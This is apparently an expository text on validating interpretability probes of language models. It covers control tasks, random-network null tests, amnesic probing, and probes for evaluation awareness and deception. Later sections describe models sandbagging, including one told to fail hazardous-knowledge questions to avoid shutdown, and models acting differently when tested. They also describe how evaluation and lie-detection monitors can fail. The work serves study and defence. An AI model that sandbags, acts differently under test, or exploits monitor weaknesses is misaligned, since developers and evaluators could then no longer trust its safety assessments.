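
Each network loses more confidence when the blur covers the region its own map marked. The damage itself can't easily explain this pattern, because both networks see the same damaged pictures. This is an advantage over the usual deletion tests on one network. If all four numbers were about 0.20, the networks' behaviour wouldn't support the difference between the maps. If all four were close to zero, either region might be enough on its own for both networks, and the experimenter would have to blur P and Q together to find out.

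## Testing probes against randomised language models

A probe might identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy even if the language model has learned no grammar. The words may already contain the information, so that the probe would do well on any network that represents different words differently. Or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. Researchers usually compare the score with chance, or with always guessing the most common label. Most probes beat these baselines, but that doesn't rule out either explanation.

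Sentiment illustrates the first problem. A language model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, called its embedding. Suppose the embeddings are random, with "good" at $(0.4, -1.1)$ and "bad" at $(-0.9, 0.2)$. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ gives "good" a score of 1.5 and "bad" a score of −1.1. The probe has learned which random vector belongs to which word, even though the network does not represent sentiment.

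One check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks when moral distinctions become readable as a language model trains, uses TF-IDF for this. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with extra weight on rare words. In one of the paper's tests, a probe on the model's activations must beat the TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

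### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the second problem. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the 45 part-of-speech tags in a standard collection of parsed sentences. They also made a control task, in which each distinct word got a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. "The", for example, might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. The random tags have about the same overall frequencies as the real ones but no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

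They define the selectivity of a probe as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer, the results in percentage points were as follows:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

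The first two probes predict grammar equally well, but the second can memorise almost any fact about individual words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably help.

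Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, the answer for each distinct word was always the same one of three options: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the meaningless one.

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that the network's layers learned anything about it. Hewitt and Liang also ran linear probes on a network with untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

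| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than probes on untrained layers, but its selectivity is much higher. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies less on word identity and more on something the network has learned. This inference is reasonable, but most of the gain in selectivity comes from the lower control score. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because it retains less information about word identity, even if it represents grammar no better.

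*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its method, which elicits tags from a language model with a prompt, scored 74.48% on a control task of random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had ranked it best in this respect. The ELMo results in the table support the objection, since the same kind of probe scored from 65% to 76% on the control task depending on the activations it received. Selectivity therefore describes a combination of probe and network, and is safest to use for comparing probes on the same activations.

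A control task also has to match the confound being tested, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let it recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Probes with the real labels did better than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

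### Replacing the network

Control tasks change the labels and keep the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that can also keep the labels and change the network. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then build $B$ null models, train a new probe on each one in the same way, and record the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

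$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the null models that score at least as high as the real network.

Suppose a sentiment probe on the trained network is right 74% of the time, and probes on three of 100 random networks do at least as well. Then $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If probes on ten random networks do at least as well, $p = 11/101 \approx 0.11$, and the researcher can't claim that training made a difference, even though 74% is far better than guessing.

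The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it would rank in the top four with probability 4/101. The added 1 also keeps $p$ above zero, and with 100 null models the smallest possible value is about 0.0099. An earlier version of the paper used only 20, which made the minimum 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network with an equally good score was enough to make a result non-significant.

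A researcher who tests many layers needs more null models, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ null models is $1/(n+1)$. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction requires $p \le 0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$ for each, which takes at least 239 null models. The researcher can use fewer by recording the best layer's score for every network, trained or random, and running a single test on those scores.

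The meaning of the p-value depends on how the researcher builds the null models:

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, texts and labels | Does training make the property easier to read? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The same, plus the learned vector for each token | Do the layers after the embeddings add anything? |
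| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between the activations | Does the result depend on particular units or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network's activations and the label frequencies | Do the activations have any relation to the labels? |

Partially trained copies of the network are another option, and show when during training a property becomes readable.

Rotation is useless as a null model for an ordinary linear probe. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, a probe with weights $Qw$ on the rotated activations computes

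$$(Qw)^\top (Qh) = w^\top Q^\top Q h = w^\top h,$$

which is what the original probe computes. Every null score then equals the observed score, and $p = 1$ whatever the network has learned. Rotation is informative for claims about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together while leaving the overall geometry alone.

Shuffling the labels is a weak test, because even a random network's activations are related to the labels if the input words are. Shuffled labels are still a convenient baseline when raw errors are hard to interpret. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, reports the proportional reduction in error relative to the average over ten shuffles. If a probe misplaces cities by 1,200 km on average with the real labels and by 3,000 km with shuffled ones, the reduction is $1 - 1200/3000 = 0.6$.

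Random labels can't show that a probe reads out an answer instead of working it out. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses them to conclude that its probe only reads out the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. The probe predicted those answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe, but did no better than chance when trained on random labels. However, no probe can learn to predict answers from labels unrelated to them, so even one powerful enough to solve the questions itself would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, which leaves a pattern for a powerful probe to learn.

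### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on every layer. The probes on the trained network all did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on networks with entirely random weights. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew towards the later layers.

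This is a surprisingly poor result for BERT, and the experiment's design may be partly responsible. Positive and negative film reviews mostly use different words, and a random network still represents different words differently. A trained network can do better on phrases such as "not bad", where counting words fails, but 1,000 sentences may include too few of them to make a visible difference.

For parts of speech, the researchers used 500 sentences and a separate probe for each layer. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

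The third experiment revisits a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average location. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks after them.

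The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Names contain clues to location, since a place that starts with "San" is more likely to be in California than in Norway. After the embeddings passed through random blocks, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. (An earlier version of the paper gives 0.12 for the embeddings alone, which is hard to reconcile with 0.38.) The trained network's final layers exceeded this null by about 25 times the null's standard deviation.

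The paper describes the improvement as slight, despite that large number. The null models all share the same embeddings, so their scores probably differ very little, which would make even a small gain equal to many standard deviations.

The comparison with random blocks doesn't by itself support Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in the embeddings. A trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would easily beat the null score of 0.38 while containing less readable information about location than the embeddings, which score 0.45. To show that the later layers add geographical knowledge, one also has to compare them with the embeddings.

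### When random networks do just as well

The probe found information about sentiment in every layer of BERT, just as it did in the random networks, so the sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks this information. The revised paper similarly says that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may still hold information about parts of speech.

The test can also miss some things that a network has learned. Suppose a label depends entirely on which words are present, and a probe on a random network gets 99% of cases right. A trained network may have learned to compute the property and store it in a single direction, but its probe can score at most one percentage point higher.

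One way to make the comparison more sensitive is to give the probe fewer training examples. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that untrained networks nearly matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of data, but fell clearly behind when it had little. With few examples, a probe can't learn a separate rule for every word, so it benefits more from a network that has already grouped the words.

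Another way to check whether a probe's result comes from the input alone is to choose examples that can't be classified by their words without regard to order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words can't identify which one did the biting. If a linear probe succeeds on the trained network but fails on random networks, the result is much harder to attribute to the input.

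Even if a probe does significantly better on a trained network than on random ones, the difference may not come from the property being tested, because the networks differ in many other ways. For example, the trained network may preserve word identity in a form that a linear probe can decode more easily. Control tasks help detect this, since a network with this advantage should also do better on random tags.

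### Encoded information and used information

Even if training put the information there, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on sentences whose tense varied.

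The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for probes of networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The control data were imperfect, because the rules that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Much of the information came from word embeddings that others had trained on a different task. When the researchers started from random embeddings, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

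They also built an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string mattered. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information their task doesn't require.

Testing whether a network uses a property requires removing that property from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with iterative nullspace projection. This algorithm trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe uses from the activations, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They applied it to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how well BERT could still predict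 words. Its accuracy was 94% before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
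| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT depends on something that the part-of-speech probes found, since deleting the same number of random dimensions did far less damage. A probe can also detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did no harm. The last row is almost impossible to interpret, because a network that loses 738 of its 768 dimensions will fail no matter which ones are deleted.

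Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy didn't correlate with its importance for BERT's predictions. But they tested only six properties, so only a very strong correlation would have been statistically significant. The phrase-start result is a better argument, but it applies only to the last layer and only when BERT could see the words it had to predict. Phrase boundaries did matter somewhat with those words hidden, and with deletions at earlier layers.

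The method can overstate a property's importance because it deletes anything that correlates with the property, and it can understate that importance because it misses information that only a non-linear probe could read. Elazar and colleagues found that some later layers could recover part of the removed information.

Many studies use a quicker version and delete only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this doesn't work. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

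Jiang observed both outcomes in small networks trained on formal tasks. In a network tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe was still right every time. In a pretrained model tracking whether a count was odd or even, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but the model lost almost all its accuracy when Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe worked. Across two pretrained models, the full deletion lowered relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. The property was also easiest to read several blocks after the layers where deleting it did the most damage, so a probe's best layer is a poor guide to where a network uses the information.

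### What a probing study should report

Méloux and colleagues want interpretability papers to report their findings as statistical estimates. Researchers should state the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error in advance, then report the remaining error, the uncertainty of the result and a comparison with explicit null models. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues also recommend preregistering analyses, using standard measures of effect size and sharing the recorded activations, so that later researchers can combine results across studies.

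For the part-of-speech experiment, such a report would specify linear probes on 500 sentences, give each layer's accuracy with an interval, and name the random networks that served as the null. It would also state that the experiment tested only which tags go with which activations, not what BERT does when someone changes the activations. Readers could then see that the study provides no evidence about whether BERT uses the part-of-speech information. This statement is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it takes no extra work and helps catch a common mistake.

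The null models require extra computation. With 100 random networks, 12 layers and ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher has to fit 12,000 additional probes. That is manageable for BERT, but running 100 random copies of a very large model is much more demanding. A researcher with limited compute may have to use fewer copies and accept a coarser p-value.

According to the paper, beating a random network is a low bar, so the test is not a complete remedy. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary benchmarks avoid many of these problems, because a model's performance on a given set of questions is well defined. But a benchmark score doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers.

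Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is. Much work on the internal mechanisms of networks aims to discover the one true algorithm that a network runs. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good or bad for a purpose, such as prediction or control. They argue that researchers can choose the purpose freely but can't choose whichever explanation they like, because once the questions and the measure of error are fixed, how well an explanation does is a fact about the network.

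## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect evaluation or prompt format?

A probe can outperform random-network and control-task baselines and still track a confound. Probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, have this problem.

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with real users, or hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested suggests a test to the model. A probe avoids this by reading the model's activations directly.

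### The probe studies of 2025

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They ran every question with each answer filled in, recorded the activation at the answer letter, and took the average difference between the two answers' activations as the evaluation direction. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

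On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from ordinary use, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. The researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat optimistic. The probe also flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests, and the researchers concluded that such tests may look artificial to models. But it also mistakenly flagged real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

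Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law. For each model they took the best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. By this measure an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as 0.7, although a probe with 0.3 tends to score ordinary use as more test-like than actual tests. They also excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend.

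In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes per family and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 with no clear trend.

One of Manek's results suggests that a probe can reach a good AUROC even when the model has not recognised an evaluation. For the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the best relative depth was 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek reports recording the activations at the input to each layer. If so, the probe worked on the token embeddings, before the network had combined information from different tokens. The activation at the answer letter would then be the embedding of "A" or "B", and the supposed evaluation direction would be the difference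 between those two embeddings. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.754, presumably because test prompts and user requests contain different words. This result would not support Manek's cautious suggestion that larger models may recognise the context earlier, because the network has not computed anything at that point.

### Crossing context with format

Test prompts usually look like benchmarks, with a neutral question and perhaps four lettered options, while prompts from ordinary use look like chat. A probe trained to separate the two can therefore succeed by detecting either the context or the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated them with a two-by-two design:

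| | Evaluation | Ordinary use (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Conversational format** | First turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First turns from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

To see why all four cells are needed, write $c=1$ for evaluation and $c=0$ for deployment, and $f=1$ for benchmark format and $f=0$ for conversational format. Suppose that a probe's average score in each cell is

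$$s = b + \alpha c + \beta f.$$

Earlier studies mostly compared benchmark tests with user chats, and $c=f$ in both. The average scores are $b+\alpha+\beta$ for the tests and $b$ for the chats, so their difference gives only the sum $\alpha+\beta$. It can't distinguish a probe that responds only to context from one that responds only to format. The other two cells separate the effects, because the average score is $b+\alpha$ for conversational tests and $b+\beta$ for rewritten user requests.

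Devbunova used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at the last token. The standard probe learned only from benchmark tests and user chats, with 1,076 prompts of each. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova sampled the user requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. A paired probe learned from all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24:

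| Probe | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

For the standard probe, switching to benchmark format in the same context raises the share by 97 points on average, and switching from deployment to evaluation in the same format raises it by only 2. For the paired probe, the two effects are about 3 and 96 points. The results are nearly the same at every layer that Devbunova reports.

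Devbunova also tested user requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone but without benchmark structure. The standard probe almost never labelled these as evaluation, so it responds to the template and not to the style. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally contained answers. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94% to 95% afterwards.

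### Whether the labels are right

The 94.5% is an error rate only if the rewritten requests count as ordinary use. The labels record where a prompt came from, but the probe is meant to detect whether the model represents the prompt as a test. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that did the rewriting, might turn a user's question about why leaves are green into one with four lettered options. Nothing in the new text shows that it came from a user, and a sensible reader would guess that it came from a test. Conversely, the first turn of a MuTual dialogue is a single line of conversation, without the reasoning problem that made it a test. Devbunova calls this cell an approximation.

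In a follow-up study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that the model makes the same mistake as the standard probe. They had a range of open models classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.491 on this dataset, which is no better than guessing. It classified more than 90% of the benchmark tests correctly but got nearly all the rewritten requests wrong. The best model in the study reached only 0.622.

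If a model infers from the format that it is being tested, a probe that accurately tracked the model's judgement would also flag the rewritten requests. The probe may equally be detecting lettered options from which the model draws no conclusion when it isn't asked. Devbunova's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. It does show that the standard probe can't separate real tests from other prompts in the same format, and that its accuracy on the usual data isn't evidence of awareness. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack awareness.

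To separate the two possibilities, one could keep a benchmark question unchanged and vary only the situation described to the model, for example by adding that a teacher is preparing a quiz and wants the answer key. If the probe's score drops, the score depends on more than the prompt's format.

### What the paired probe may have learned

In the paired design, context is still tied to the source of the text, because both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do. A probe could get nearly everything right by learning to tell the topics people ask chatbots about, which ShareGPT requests cover in either form, from school and university questions and lines from MuTual. So although the paired probe's results appear to fix the problem, it seems premature to describe the design as recovering a genuine context signal, as Nayan and colleagues do.

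The 100% score on conversational tests is suspicious. If a single line of dialogue contains no sign of a test, a probe that labels every such line as evaluation has probably learned to recognize MuTual's style. Length could also help the probe, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and Devbunova matched length only in the standard probe's training data. The rewritten requests also repeat the content of requests in the conversational cell. Unless the random split into training and test prompts kept each request together with its rewrite, the probe may have seen the content of some test prompts during training.

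One could test this by running the paired probe on sources it wasn't trained on. The conversational tests could come from a different dataset and the user requests from WildChat, another collection of real chats, with some of those requests rewritten as benchmark questions. If the probe learned something that tests have in common, it should still separate the new tests from the new requests in both formats. If it learned to recognize the original sources instead, its accuracy should fall sharply, most likely on the conversational tests, because MuTual was its only source of them.

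Devbunova reports a partial result of this kind. She applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Neither probe had seen prompts from these sources, and both labelled every prompt as deployment, even though all of them were evaluation prompts. Devbunova concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the paired probe having learned a general concept of evaluation, although the labels are again a problem, since a blunt request for something harmful may look to the model like an ordinary user's.

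A simpler check would be to train a probe to separate ShareGPT requests from WildChat requests, all of which come from ordinary use rather than evaluations. If the probe is right 95% of the time, differences in source alone can produce a high score. This check resembles the control tasks for part-of-speech probes, with source in place of word identity.

The experiment used one model and one random seed, 42. The seed is probably the smaller concern. Logistic regression has essentially one solution for given data, so a new seed would mainly change which prompts Devbunova sampled and how they were split, and that is unlikely to explain a gap between 94.5% and 7.2%. It is less clear whether other models would give the same result. Nayan and colleagues tested many models' answers on the dataset but did not retrain Devbunova's probes.

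### Probes that claim to survive the confound

Nayan and colleagues do have probe results that count against a format explanation. They trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though rewriting reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the internal representation doesn't depend on format. However, the rewritten prompts keep their topics, and the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so a probe that had learned which topics occur in tests would score just as well on the rewritten prompts.

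Heidari and colleagues computed their direction from 16 pairs of prompts instead of training on benchmarks. The prompts in each pair differed only in a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so they had the same format, topic and source. In all six models studied, the direction distinguished questions in the honesty benchmark MASK from WildChat requests, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

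This is a better way to find a direction, but the test reintroduces the confound. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. A direction can therefore separate them for reasons unrelated to evaluation, as the two-letter direction apparently did. The probe scores also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no higher than for random directions.

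### Evidence from models' answers and behaviour

Other evidence for evaluation awareness doesn't depend on probes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Needham and others showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent. Devbunova gives the corresponding human figure as about 0.92. In *EvalDetectBench* itself, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts.

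These results show that models can often tell tests from ordinary use when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted. Their answers can also depend on format and source as much as a probe's output can. Li and colleagues measured one source effect with a larger crossed design. Six models each supplied transcripts from ordinary use, and the same six judged all the transcripts. Because every judge saw every source, the researchers could separate the effect of the judge from that of the source. All the judges rated the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On a scale from 0 to 1, these scored 0.155 lower than the others on average, although none of the transcripts came from a test. Which model had written the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A study that takes its examples of ordinary use from Claude will therefore make models look better at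 recognising tests.

Interventions test more directly whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour, which is the question that matters for safety. Devbunova describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it was being evaluated, then found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed this behaviour. Unlike a null model, this model is known to contain the mechanism, so researchers can use it to check whether a method finds the mechanism, but not to show that ordinary models have it too.

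*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on another model of this kind, which produces a marker in its output when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and adding a statement that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero on every dataset. The datasets stayed the same, so the marker depended on the content of these statements and not just on the format. Steering the model's activations worked less well than adding the statements.

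Results in unmodified models are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to avoid being shut down by failing questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while telling the model in one sentence that it was now deployed recovered 83%. They suspect that the model doesn't use the representation found by the probe when it sandbags. The best sparse autoencoder feature they tried recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered more than 20%, which shows why steering experiments need unrelated directions for comparison.

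Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction at three layers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points, rising when they steered towards evaluation and falling when they steered towards deployment. Steering along random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the evaluation direction influences behaviour, but a direction that represented exam-like text might have the same effect.

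### Designing a test that separates the two

A crossed design requires the experimenter to name the suspected confound and vary it independently of the label. Devbunova did this for format, but source remained confounded because each source had only one label. Crossing every suspected confound soon becomes impractical. Format, source, length and the label, at two levels each, already require 16 cells.

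Random assignment can help separate evaluation from prompt format. Researchers can take prompts from several sources, in both formats, and randomly add to each one a believable statement that it comes from a test or from a real user. The label then has no systematic connection with format, source, topic or length. A probe trained on these prompts could still learn to detect the wording of the statements, so the final test should use prompts from new sources that only imply whether they come from a test or a real user, with both formats included in each group.

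The number of sources matters more here than the number of prompts. A thousand lines from MuTual show precisely how a probe treats MuTual, but MuTual is only one example of a conversational test. Leaving out each of ten sources in turn would be a much better test of whether the probe detects evaluation, even with only a hundred prompts from each.

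## What lie-detection probes measure

Someone who lies states something they believe to be false. A truth probe detects only part of this, using a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. A deception probe is meant to detect that the model is misleading someone. These targets differ, though researchers often use one probe in place of the other. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead with statements that aren't false, which a truth probe would not be expected to flag.

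### Building a probe from contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that later researchers have tested repeatedly. For one of them, they took true scientific facts and inserted each as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activation $h_t$ at every token of the reply except the last five, since up to that point the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They then trained a logistic regression to identify which instruction came first. To score a new reply of $T$ tokens, one averages the token scores,

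$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t + b),$$

and flags the reply if $s$ exceeds a threshold, which one can set so that it flags only 1% of a sample of honest replies.

This training data contains no lies. Every reply is true, and the researchers wrote it in themselves. The probe learns how activations differ after an order to deceive, and only its performance on other data can show whether that difference has to do with deception. According to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that the probe hadn't seen in training. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate fell to 73.2%.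 (AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the correction shouldn't affect it.)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a second probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to either tell the truth or deceive someone.

### What else varies with lying

In most training sets, several simpler properties coincide with the label "lie":

| Property | How it comes to coincide with lying |
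|---|---|
| Factual falsehood | The examples of lies are false statements, and the examples of honesty are true ones |
| Low-probability text | Developers train models to be honest, so a false reply is usually less likely than a true one |
| Obedience | The model lies because an instruction tells it to, or breaks its general training in honesty by lying |
| Persona | The model lies while playing a character and tells the truth as an ordinary assistant |
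| Output symbol | The honest answer is always "Yes" or "1", and the lie is always the other symbol |

Lying can correlate positively or negatively with obedience. One case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly, so every lie is also an act of obedience. If a model invents an answer without such an instruction, the lie goes against its training.

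Even a probe trained to detect factual truth can learn something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic not included in their training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements, along with negated statements about companies, to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

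One explanation is that the probes partly detected whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". A probe that detected only this and was right on 82% of the original statements would be right on about 18% of their negations. The probes' actual accuracy on the negations was between that figure and chance. Jayabahu describes later work by Bürger and others, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two.

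*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* points out that researchers often validate lie detectors on data closely related to the training data. Properties that coincide in the training data also coincide there, so such problems are easy to miss.

### Setting truth against its confounds

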